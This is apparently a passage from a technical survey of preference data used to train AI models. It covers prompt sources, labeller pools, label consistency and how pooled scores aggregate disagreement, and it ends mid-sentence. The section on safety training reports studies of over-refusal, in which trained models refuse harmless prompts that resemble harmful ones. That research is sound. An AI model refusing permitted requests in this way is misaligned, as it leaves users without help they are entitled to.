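| Crowdworkers' conversations | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, PRISM | Topics that the instructions suggest | Whatever the instructions leave out |
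| Forum posts | Reddit, Stack Exchange | Questions that people put to other people | Drafting and editing jobs |
| Public comparison sites | Chatbot Arena | Volunteers trying out models, some with harmful requests | People who never visit such sites |
| Synthetic prompts | Tülu 3's persona prompts | Skills that the developer specified | Needs that nobody thought to specify |

The InstructGPT prompts came from customers using the Playground, a web page for trying out OpenAI's models. On such prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT to FLAN and T0, two models trained mostly on academic language tasks. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), this indicates that academic tasks do not fully represent how people use deployed models. Conversely, training only on customers' tasks made the model worse at some academic ones.

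Crowdworkers write prompts that closely follow the instructions they are given. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects, and in 4% of the pairs that Movva and colleagues analysed, the responses differ in whether they directly address a question about abortion, which few assistants are asked about so often. In Chatbot Arena, 16% of the analysed pairs differ in whether the response refuses. When Ivison and colleagues trained on Arena votes, their model's safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with the 2023 votes and to 58.1 with the 2024 votes. The voters' preference for compliance lowered the scores, but only because the prompts included enough requests that a model ought to refuse.

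A dataset's subject matter is a poor guide to what a model gains from it. Training on 500,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites best known for programming, lowered the coding score from 45.1 to 39.6 and raised truthfulness from 56.6 to 67.4. Comparing whole datasets also mixes the effect of the prompts with that of the responses and labels. *Tulu 3* (2024) partly separated these effects by keeping the prompts from UltraFeedback and two other public datasets and pairing them with new responses and labels. This produced better models than the original pairs did, so a dataset's reputation may owe little to its prompts.

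### More prompts, new prompts and targeted prompts

The Tülu 3 team also varied the prompts while keeping the same procedure for writing and scoring responses.

- **Number.** Results improved on several benchmarks as the number of different prompts grew. The final mixtures held about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion one.
- **Repetition.** UltraFeedback has four responses to each of its roughly 64,000 prompts, which allows up to six pairs per prompt. A set of 383,000 pairs built this way did about as well as one of 64,000, and slightly worse on three benchmarks.
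- **Novelty.** The team compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen during SFT with unseen prompts from the same sources. The unseen ones did slightly better, and the best mixture contained both.

Repetition probably adds so little because the extra pairs only rearrange responses already in the data. The advantage of new prompts is less certain. For the smaller model, adding unseen prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, gave a lower average score than using only the WildChat prompts already used in SFT, though the mixture for the larger model includes almost 83,000 of the unseen ones. These effects are small, since the 14 mixtures that *Tulu 3* lists all averaged between 60.5 and 62.3.

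Prompts aimed at a particular skill gave uneven results. The team had a model write prompts for mathematics, coding and precise instruction-following, based on descriptions of imaginary people. Only the instruction-following set improved its target skill, and it was also the only set with specially built pairs. GPT-4o loosened one requirement in each prompt, and the answer to the loosened prompt became the rejected response to the original. The two responses therefore differ on the requirement that the model should learn to respect, which may explain the improvement better than the prompts do.

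Ivison and colleagues tested targeted prompts as unlabelled training prompts for PPO. They compared three sets: the GSM8K training set, mathematical prompts from several datasets, and a random 20,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the GSM8K prompts, accuracy on GSM8K's test questions rose from 46% to 62%. With a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on UltraFeedback, prompts from outside UltraFeedback gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own, probably because the reward model scored responses to unfamiliar prompts inaccurately.

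That gain came from training on the same kind of question as the test. Extra prompts are useful only where the reward model can judge the answers, and shifting the prompts towards mathematics and code did not improve a general assistant. The average over all benchmarks fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with each of four reward models, and even the GSM8K scores showed no consistent improvement. In a later run on a Llama 3 model, the same shift lowered the average from 65.8 to 58.9, mostly because the reasoning score dropped from 60.8 to 40.6.

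### Hard prompts

One might expect a model to learn most from prompts that it answers badly. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, found the opposite. They had each model write ten responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, scored them with a reward model, and counted a prompt as hard if the average score was low. For training, they sampled five responses to each prompt and paired the best with the worst. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on the hardest quarter of the prompts, or on an equal number drawn from the rest:

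| Model | Before | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Trained on hard prompts alone, the Tülu model gained about half as much as it did from the easier ones, and Llama gained nearly as much. But adding the hard prompts to the rest brought no further improvement. For the first two models, dropping the hardest quarter gave slightly better results than the full dataset, and dropping more helped further. With only the easiest 30% of prompts, the Tülu model scored 38.9, compared with 34.4 on the full dataset and 33.5 on a random 30%. Its ArenaHard score also rose, from 38.8 with the full dataset to 40.1.

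Three attempts to make the hard prompts useful for training failed. Presenting the prompts in order from easy to hard did not help, and neither did picking the chosen response from 20 samples instead of five. Taking the chosen responses to hard prompts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model made no difference to the length-corrected score in one setting and lowered it to 26.1 in another. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the model is limited by its capacity rather than by poor chosen responses. The result with the Llama responses resembles Geng and colleagues' finding that pairs written by models far stronger than the student can make the student worse.

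There are reasons not to discard hard prompts routinely. The Bradley–Terry model does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale, so a prompt's average reward could partly reflect a tendency of the reward model to score certain kinds of request higher. Average reward still seems a reasonable measure of difficulty, since it agreed with GPT-4o's grading into four levels more than 85% of the time. A bigger concern is that Xiao and colleagues suggest choosing the share of prompts to keep by the trained model's score on AlpacaEval 2, one of the two benchmarks on which they report the gain. Both benchmarks measure general chat, so the results do not show whether easy prompts are also the best preparation for difficult mathematics or code.

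### Other prompt sets and other languages

In their study of DPO's upward and downward pushes, Wang and colleagues also tested how much training on one set of prompts affects answers to another. They trained two small models on UltraFeedback. At each stage, they used a product of gradients like the one above to estimate whether the next update would move each model towards its final answers to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data.

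At every stage examined, updates computed entirely on UltraFeedback moved the models towards their eventual answers to Anthropic's prompts. Those answers are whatever the models ended up writing, so the method measures how consistently a change carries over, not whether it is an improvement. Both prompt sets also consist of requests for help, so the result only shows training carrying over between fairly similar prompts.

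A change of language looks like a longer one, yet preferences learned in English often survive it. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) includes a test on posts from three Reddit forums. The researchers trained reward models on the English comparisons and tested them on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The table shows how often the model picked the preferred reply, averaged over the three languages, where guessing would give 50%:

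| Forum | Without preference training | After training in English |
|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | 58% | 61% |
| Science questions | 57% | 59% |
| Simple explanations | 53% | 65% |

Other tests had similar results. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024), reward models trained on English preferences scored higher on average than models trained in the language of the test. *Reuse Your Rewards* (2024) used a reward model from one language to train a policy that writes in another. Human judges preferred the policy's output to the SFT model's, for both summaries and open-ended dialogue. However, *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) found that translating responses into English before scoring them lowered performance in every language except English.

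The labels in the Reddit test come from users of English-language forums. A reward model that does well on the Korean version predicts those users' preferences from Korean text, but Korean speakers might well have chosen differently. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that InstructGPT, trained on English instructions, was biased towards the values of English-speaking people. Successful transfer between languages also spreads that bias.

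### From harmful requests to harmless ones

Safety training gives the clearest example of training affecting prompts it was not meant for. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests can begin to refuse safe ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters learned to withstand over 90% of harmful prompts, but their refusal rates on prompts that only seemed toxic rose above 20%. The researchers also followed a few individual prompts through a smaller model's training, and its chance of refusing an entirely normal one reached about 10% in the early and middle stages.

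The researchers trained these models to imitate refusals of toxic prompts, without rejected responses, but the mechanism is the one described at the start of this section. Toxic prompts affect the parameters in similar ways, so a model trained to refuse some of them tends to refuse the others too. It also tends to refuse harmless prompts that affect the parameters similarly.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) looks for the cause in the harmless parts of harmful prompts. For example, a request for a convincing email that tricks an employee into revealing a password contains a harmless request for a convincing email to an employee, and a model may learn to associate that wording with refusal. The researchers had GPT-4o strip the explicitly harmful words from training prompts. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it refused were closer to these stripped prompts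 than the ones it answered were. This is a correlation, but it suggests adding harmless prompts with the same wording to the training data and marking the helpful answer as better.

Changing the responses can also help. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), training on rationales alone led to fewer false refusals than training on statements of refusal at each of four dataset sizes, from 256 to 2,048 examples. OpenAI went further and changed the goal of its safety training. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), o3 had refusal training, while GPT-5 Thinking was trained to give the safest useful answer it could.

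Training a model to refuse does not always lead to over-refusal. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) covers models that answer questions about images and should decline when the image does not contain the answer. After DPO, one model refused 88.7% of the time in the main test condition, while two from another family refused 40.4% and 31.1%. The researchers detected no false refusals on a set of harmless control questions. How far refusal spreads therefore depends on the model as well as the prompts. Razin and colleagues saw the reverse problem, in which DPO on pairs of refusals made refusals less common.

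### When the prompts give a feature a bad name

The thrift-shop example from the first section shows how prompts can distort what a dataset appears to teach. The 34-point penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment probably arose because the subject had little to do with most of the requests. Movva and colleagues estimate such effects with a logistic regression:

Pr(A is chosen) = σ(α + β_f × z + γ × d)

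Here z is how much more response A shows the feature than response B, d is the difference in length, and β_f is the effect of the feature. The formula has no term for the prompt, so β_f is an average over the prompts in the dataset. Suppose that stressing sustainability has an effect of −40 points when it is irrelevant to the prompt and +20 when the user has asked about the environment. If 95% of the pairs come from prompts where it is irrelevant, the average effect is −37 points, which hides the positive effect.

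A reward model or policy takes the prompt as input, so it could learn when an effect holds as well as its average direction. But training does little to teach this if the data contains almost no prompts where the effect reverses. Movva and colleagues warn that such a model may still penalise responses for discussing sustainability where the subject is relevant and important. They suggest sampling responses that counteract the association. That would also require suitable prompts, such as questions about cutting household waste, with pairs in which the better answer discusses the environment.

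In the same analysis, Movva and colleagues predicted labels from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of a text's meaning, and found that adding the prompt to the text did not improve the predictions. Their explanation is that responses often reveal what the user asked, so the result does not necessarily mean that prompts hardly matter. For example, an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000" states both the destination and the budget.

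Two other explanations are possible. The first is that both responses in a pair share a prompt, so subtracting one embedding from the other may cancel much of the prompt's contribution. A simple predictor could then miss cases where the prompt changes the value of a feature. The second is that the dataset may contain few such cases. If so, a model can fit the labels almost perfectly while ignoring when a preference applies, and nobody would notice until the prompts changed. A fine-tuned reward model predicted the labels better than the embeddings did, but it is also a much more powerful predictor, so its higher accuracy doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

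Comparisons between datasets suggest that context matters. Movva and colleagues had an AI judge mark the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lowered it in Anthropic's data. Arena voters strongly preferred an informal tone, while PRISM's labellers disliked it more than any other feature tested. The datasets also have different labellers, so the prompts may not explain all of these differences. But a model trained on a mixture of these datasets receives only the prompt and has to infer from it which preference to follow.

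### Training for a change of prompts

To compensate for the narrowness of its customers' prompts, OpenAI mixed a small fraction of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning stage. This roughly preserved the gains in human preference and reduced the losses on academic tasks, and in several cases the model outperformed GPT-3. OpenAI found this more effective than a stronger penalty for diverging from the reference model.

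Later methods change the loss itself. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, use *distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains a model for the worst case within a set distance of the training data. Since nobody can list all the prompts that users might send, their method alters the numerical representation *h* of each training prompt. It searches for the small change δ that makes the loss on the pair as high as possible, at a cost that grows with the size of the change:

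worst-case loss = max over δ of [loss(h + δ, y_w, y_l) − (γ/2) × ‖δ‖²]

The policy then trains on the altered prompt. A smaller γ allows larger changes and so prepares the model for prompts further from the training set. TPO adds similar protection against changes in the mix of user groups and in the labels. To test it, Jian and Yang replaced words in the test prompts with synonyms and measured how often each model ranked the preferred response higher. These are the results for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, where the last column covers the worst of six groups of examples:

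| Training | Original prompts | Reworded prompts | Reworded, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 83.2% | 77.0% |
| WDPO, which guards against any shift in the data | 84.9% | 85.1% | 82.2% |
| TPO, prompt protection only | 85.9% | 84.7% | 81.1% |
| TPO, all three protections | 87.0% | 85.5% | 82.6% |

Rewording the prompts lowered DPO's score by nearly 4 points. TPO recovered more than half of that loss, with a larger benefit for the worst group. The older WDPO came within half a point of TPO on reworded prompts, so separating the three kinds of shift added little there. Synonyms are also a mild test, because asking for something new changes a prompt far more than rewording an old request does. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the rewording lowered plain DPO's score by only about 1 point. In a broader check on an 8-billion-parameter model, TPO raised the IFEval score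 from 75.4 to between 77.5 and 79.6, depending on its settings, and changed scores on five other benchmarks by at most 1.4 points.

In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) think that protecting against changes in the prompts is usually a mistake. A method that prepares for the worst case may give weight to prompts nobody would send, which makes its updates too cautious and slows learning on real prompts. Developers can also reduce uncertainty about prompts by collecting more of them, whereas human judgements stay noisy however many are collected. Their method therefore guards only against errors in the labels. This makes sense when the training prompts come from the product's own users, as in their application, a maternal health programme whose staff describe which mothers to prioritise. It is harder to defend when a model is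 trained on a public dataset, because somebody else collected the prompts for another purpose.

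## Human labellers: who they are and what they prefer

A preference dataset consists of prompts, responses and labels. Two people may label the same pair of responses differently because they want different things from an assistant, because they are following different instructions, or because one of them skimmed the text. The label doesn't record the reason for the choice, so the training loss treats all these cases the same way.

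### The main pools

OpenAI's pool of labellers for InstructGPT was small and closely supervised. Ouyang and colleagues recruited about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company, after a screening test. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), candidates flagged sensitive speech, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers treated 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off. Those hired received training and detailed instructions, and could ask about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

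Anthropic gave its crowdworkers more freedom. Coyne reports that Bai and colleagues selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, rather than by agreement. They banned a few whose work was very poor and let the rest interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They hoped that a large and varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more thoroughly checked one.

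| Pool | How people came to take part | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors | Passed a screening test | Ranked four to nine responses to prompts that were mostly other people's |
| Anthropic crowdworkers | Held varied, sophisticated conversations | Chose between two responses at each turn of their own conversations |
| Chatbot Arena users | Visited a public website | Voted between two models' answers to their own prompts |
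| Reddit users | Already used the forums | Voted on replies that other people had written |
| PRISM participants | Joined a research study | Held conversations about values and scored the responses on a 100-point scale |
| Community Alignment participants | Belonged to balanced national samples | Held conversations about values and chose between responses written to differ |

Whether a selection method is sensible depends on what the labellers are for. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles:

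- **Extension.** Labellers apply the developers' own standards to more cases than the developers have time for. They should think like the developers, who can check them against model answers and overrule them.
- **Evidence.** Labellers help the developers find something out. If it is a fact, the developers should look for expertise, and agreement between labellers is a useful check. If it is what the public thinks, they need a representative sample, and disagreement is part of the finding.
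- **Authority.** Labellers decide how the model should behave, much as a jury decides a case. Their standing comes from being a random or representative group, so developers should not remove people for giving unexpected answers.

Coyne classifies InstructGPT's use of labellers as extension and Anthropic's as evidence. Paid experts suit questions of fact, such as whether a technical answer is correct, but their expertise does not qualify them to represent the public's taste. The balanced samples in Community Alignment would suit a survey of opinion or a claim to authority. Mixing these roles can defeat a project's purpose. For instance, a developer who wants to learn what the public finds offensive should not start by rejecting candidates who disagree with the research team.

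### How often labellers agree

Ouyang and colleagues found that the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random choices. If two labellers each have the same independent chance of picking the more popular response, that chance is about 84%, so roughly one label in six would go against the majority view. Greater familiarity with the task may not raise agreement much. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time when they judged summaries themselves.

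OpenAI also hired a separate group of labellers who produced none of the training data. These *held-out labellers* had not taken the screening test, but they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. Screening for agreement with the researchers therefore did not clearly make labellers agree more with one another, though the two groups may have judged comparisons of different difficulty. The held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did.

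In a further test, Ouyang and colleagues divided the training labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the group left out. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the group left out. The first figure is about as high as the agreement rate between two labellers, so the reward models predicted a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller's choices would.

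These results make it unlikely that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of a few dozen individuals. They are much weaker evidence about people in general:

- The five groups had all passed the same test and worked for the same researchers. The held-out labellers skipped the test but came from the same two vendors.
- GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all. People with very different values can agree that an answer to the question is better than one that ignores it.
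- Over 96% of the dataset was in English, so agreement on it reveals little about speakers of other languages.

Ouyang and colleagues call the held-out test preliminary. They leave open how the models would fare with broader groups of users, or on requests where people disagree about the right behaviour.

### Preferences that reverse between datasets

The differences between pools are larger than the InstructGPT results might suggest. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a response changes its chance of winning in several public datasets, after allowing for length:

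| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Chatbot Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate description | −14 |
| Anthropic | Goes along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 |
| Anthropic | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| PRISM | Declines to give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
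| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

Of the features that Movva and colleagues found in Arena, refusing a request is the most disliked, while Anthropic's data favours refusals of violent or illegal requests. When they read the Arena pairs in which this feature was strongest, they found that the refusal was usually correct and the winning response was often unsafe, so needless refusals do not fully explain the result. The penalty for avoiding sexual content also remained after they removed every pair containing an explicit refusal.

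The split over jokes and informality described in the previous section is part of a wider pattern. Reddit and Arena tend to fall on one side, and Anthropic's data, PRISM and Community Alignment on the other. Reddit users also favoured responses that were critical and stressed bad consequences, while Community Alignment's labellers disliked such responses.

The labellers' instructions could explain much of the table's contrast over refusals, which might otherwise suggest that Arena voters are reckless and Anthropic's workers careful. For the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data, workers were asked to pick the *more* harmful response, and their choices were then reversed to produce the labels. These labels show that the workers could recognise the more harmful answer when they were looking for it, but not that they would prefer to have their own requests refused. An Arena voter who types in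 a forbidden request presumably wants to see it answered.

During the InstructGPT project, the instructions to labellers changed while the labellers stayed much the same. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness to the user first when comparing responses for the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore favour complying with a dangerous request in one phase and refusing it in the other, without any change of values.

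The preferences a dataset measures also depend on which responses its participants compare. PRISM and Community Alignment gave participants the same instruction but measured different preferences, as the section on paired responses described. PRISM's participants disliked models that declined to give an opinion. Community Alignment's participants could dislike this just as much, but their dataset would barely show it if few of its pairs differed in this way.

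To isolate the effect of people, one can look for differences between labellers within a single dataset. Movva and colleagues did this for Community Alignment, which records who made each choice. In the regression from the previous section, they replaced the single effect β_f of a feature with a separate effect for each labeller *k*:

β_f,k ~ Normal(β_f, τ_f²)

A large τ_f means that labellers differ a lot in how they respond to the feature. The most divisive feature was the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists, with a τ of 0.42 against 0.22 for the next. Paragraphs lowered a response's win rate by 48 percentage points overall, but an estimated 18% of labellers preferred them. People doing the same task therefore do have different preferences, and in this dataset they differed most over layout rather than politics or morals. However, the participants wrote their own prompts, so some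 of the difference may come from the prompts rather than the people.

### Training on one group's ratings

A better-controlled test gives different groups the same material and trains a separate model on each group's answers. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each person rated five responses on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, using a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings.

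The prompts all concerned gender, so that differences in topic would not obscure differences between people. Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a model with no safety training, wrote all the responses. For some, it was told to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a promoter of equality. Some of the 1,761 responses were extremely offensive. About three people rated each response on average.

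Ali and colleagues found that some groups rated the responses differently. They then used DPO to train models on the ratings of one group at a time, with equal numbers of ratings on both sides of each comparison. They repeated this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini score the outputs. In the table, the third column converts their estimates into an example, a response to which half of the first group would attribute the quality:

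| Groups compared | Quality | Second group's share, if the first group's is 50% | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Toxicity | 45% | Women's model 3.4 points lower |
| Liberals and conservatives | Emotional awareness | 56% | Liberals' model 5.0 points higher |
| White and Black participants | Emotional awareness | 59% | White participants' model 4.7 points higher |

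Differences between demographic groups are modest and vary with the quality being rated. Political outlook and ethnicity had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity, and Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. Across all five, Ali and colleagues estimated 70 demographic effects and found 7 significant at the 5% level, compared with about three or four expected by chance. Four of the seven had p-values of 0.001 or less, so chance is unlikely to explain all seven.

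Compared with the overall effect of training, the differences between groups were small for toxicity but large for emotional awareness. Training on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24 points, about seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings. Training on everybody's emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by only 8 points, so a difference of 5 between two groups is substantial. Changing how the ratings were combined could shift toxicity more than changing the group did, as the next section explains.

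The study's design limits what these figures can support. Participants rated responses individually, and Ali and colleagues later built preference pairs by matching higher-rated responses with lower-rated ones. Each participant saw only five responses from a large pool, so the two ratings in most pairs probably came from different people. A pair may therefore reflect a difference in how strict the raters were as much as any difference between the responses.

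The groups were also small. Only 138 participants were Black, so they gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, and the matching set from White participants could not have been larger. If responses were assigned at random, about two-thirds of those in either set would be missing from the other. Some of the difference between the two models could therefore come from which responses each group happened to see. Repeating the training on seven starting models does not remove this problem, because all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings.

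Conservative and Black participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did. Yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to the models trained on conservative and Black participants' ratings. Perhaps generous raters accept more mediocre responses, so the model learns less from their ratings about what good ones look like. GPT-4o-mini may also judge emotional awareness more as liberal or White participants do. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on 50 responses, but two people cannot represent the groups in the study. A lower score therefore doesn't prove that the model serves conservative or Black users worse.

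The study shows that a group's ratings can measurably affect a model. The size of the effect in an ordinary assistant is harder to predict. This is because all seven models were versions without safety training, which had plenty of room to become less toxic, and every prompt concerned a subject on which men and women might well differ.

### Whether the labels are preferences at all

All these comparisons assume that a label records something the labeller actually prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it often may not. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated the same political question months later. People answer questions on which they have no opinion because they want to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues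 sort labels into four kinds:

- a *non-attitude*, where the labeller has no preference and answers because the task demands it
- a *constructed preference*, which the labeller forms on the spot from whatever is most noticeable
- a *measurement artefact*, where the labeller has misread the response or misunderstood the task
- a *genuine preference*, which stays much the same when the question returns later or in other words

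Ghafouri and colleagues looked for non-attitudes, constructed preferences and artefacts in PRISM by finding cases where a participant had scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it can seem either balanced or evasive. Of 44 repeated ratings that differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine preference. They picked these cases for their inconsistency, so the proportions do not apply to PRISM as a whole.

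In their other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers judged that the prompts in each of three pairs made the same request in different words. A labeller's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

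To find out whether inconsistency affects the overall result, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each labeller:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the labeller's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random set of the labeller's ratings

The more consistent half of the labellers rated prompts as more harmful by 13 points on average. Filtering out inconsistent labellers reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Collecting more labels of the same kind would average out random noise, but it would not remove the inconsistent labellers' bias towards leniency.

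This result matters for safety data, but the ratio is a questionable measure of whether a labeller has a stable opinion, because it does not compare repeated ratings of the same prompt. Suppose one labeller gives 10 to a worried parent's question about self-harm and 90 to a request for methods, while another gives both 90. The first labeller's ratings vary more within the theme, so she could count as less consistent, even though she may be drawing a distinction that the other ignores. Some of the link between consistency and strictness could therefore come from the way the ratio works.

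Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five labellers, a realistic number for this kind of work. The majority verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew panels only from the more consistent half of labellers, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half, compared with panels drawn from everyone. A randomly chosen half might also have changed some verdicts, and without that figure it is hard to tell how many of the changes are due to inconsistency.

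Another reply is that scores are less stable than comparisons. A participant may give two responses 87 and 80 in a generous mood, and 54 and 47 on a worse day. The first response still scores higher, and a preference pair records only which response was preferred. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering an abstract question, and that labellers probably have stable preferences where one response is clearly better.

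There is also evidence that labels carry information. If most labels were arbitrary, OpenAI's reward models could not have predicted, nearly 70% of the time, the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on. Some of Community Alignment's participants explained their choices in writing, and Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method had detected in each pair. At least one of the four detected features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, against 33% for four random features that were absent from the pair. Many labellers were evidently responding to differences they could describe.

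Even when labellers' judgements share a signal, the measurement may be unsound, because they might all be responding to the same superficial cue, such as length or a flattering tone. They may also interpret the question differently, with one person taking "helpful" to mean informative and another taking it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answers every time, so repeating the questions would not reveal the misunderstanding. Coyne similarly criticises InstructGPT's instruction to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" for leaving labellers to guess whether to apply the company's standards, the public's or their own. Ouyang and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when they asked labellers whether an output was potentially harmful. Answering required too much speculation about how people would use the output, so the team asked about specific features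 instead, such as whether it contained violent content.

Carelessness explains some bad labels, and routine checks can catch part of it. Ali and colleagues discarded about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving uniform answers. But Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persist among people who pass such checks. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer could not avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people.

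Ghafouri and colleagues propose showing each labeller 5% to 8% of the items a second time, ideally in a later session. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a labelling budget of $5,000, which is cheap enough to be worth trying even if the 18.6% figure is too high. They acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that filtering or down-weighting labels based on these repeats produces a better reward model.

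A developer would still have to decide what to do with inconsistent labellers. Removing them is ordinary quality control if their job is to apply the company's standards. But if they are meant to represent the public, removing them would exclude many of the more lenient labellers in PluriHarms and make the remaining panel look stricter than the population it came from.

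## Disagreement between labellers and how it is combined

When two labellers disagree about a pair, the training data contains the same comparison with opposite labels. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry score treats this as random error around one shared preference. If 60% of labels favour response A over response B, the DPO loss is lowest when the model predicts a 60% probability that A is preferred, which corresponds to a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

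A 60% to 40% margin for response A can come from two different populations of labellers. Every labeller may find the responses nearly equal and pick A slightly more often, in which case it hardly matters which one the model gives. Or 60% of labellers may always want A and 40% always want B, so a model that always gives A disappoints the same people every time. A developer who has only the pooled labels cannot tell these cases apart.

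### How pooling can overrule a majority

With three or more responses, a pooled score can even put first a response that most labellers rank lower. Suppose that three labellers rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Their win rates are:

| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

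Three of the five labellers prefer response A to both B and C, but B has the best average rank because all five prefer it to C. If the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each pair, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled labels ranks B first. The best-fitting scores are about 0.3 for B, 0 for A and −1.2 for C. These scores imply that B beats A 58% of the time, although labellers chose B in only 40% of the comparisons between the two.

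The winner depends partly on which pairs the developer compares, even if no labeller changes their mind. If the developer compares only A with B, A comes first. If the data include all three pairs, A and B tie when comparisons between them make up half the data, and A leads when they make up more. Adding near copies of C helps B, because each gives B another unanimous win while A's average stays at 60%.

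Full rankings of several responses, like those collected for InstructGPT, contain every pair equally often. Many other datasets have only one pair per prompt, so a majority can decide each pair. The problem can still arise between kinds of response, such as direct, cautious and evasive answers, because a reward model generalises across prompts and may have to rank them.

### What social choice theory proves

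Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general rule behind the example using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. If pairs are sampled uniformly, data is unlimited and any response can receive any score, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their average win rate. This gives the same ranking as the *Borda count*, a voting rule. The result covers any *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the model, such as who the labeller was or which instructions they followed.

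The Borda count does not reflect how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families, and ask whether it should mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit because the information wastes their time, and the other 20% gain 10 units, mentioning the grant has an average benefit of +1.2 but loses 80% of comparisons. But giving extreme preferences less weight can be a safeguard, since catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

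Pooled scores rank responses by average benefit if the hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every response. But no method can recover that ranking in every case from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

Labellers may also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, the three supporters of A could claim to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%.

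Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, check reward learning against two requirements from voting theory:

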